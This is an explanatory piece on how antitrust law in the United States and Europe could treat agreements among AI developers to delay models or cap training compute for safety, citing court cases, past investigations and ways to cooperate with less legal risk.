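American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. A joint promise to delay new models or cap the computing used to train them could look like such an agreement, even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that the society could not justify a ban on competition by claiming that competition was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

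Companies may face an investigation even if they have done nothing illegal. In 2019 the Justice Department began investigating four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the matter the following year, but the investigation gave other companies a reason to be wary of joint promises that an administration dislikes. President Trump's signature on the 2026 accord makes a federal case over that document unlikely for now. But it doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law, or bind the next administration or the state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases.

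Antitrust law also protects the public against agreements to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal requirement. The signatories of the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. These meetings could spread good precautions, but they could also help the companies agree to do only the minimum that all of them will accept.

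Developers can cooperate with less legal risk by sharing information about dangers, developing common tests and letting an independent body publish the results, provided that each company decides for itself what to release. A law that required every developer to stop at the same threshold would remove the need for an agreement, and Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law. Without either, a company can announce on its own that it will slow down if its rivals do, but it takes a legal risk if it negotiates the terms with them.
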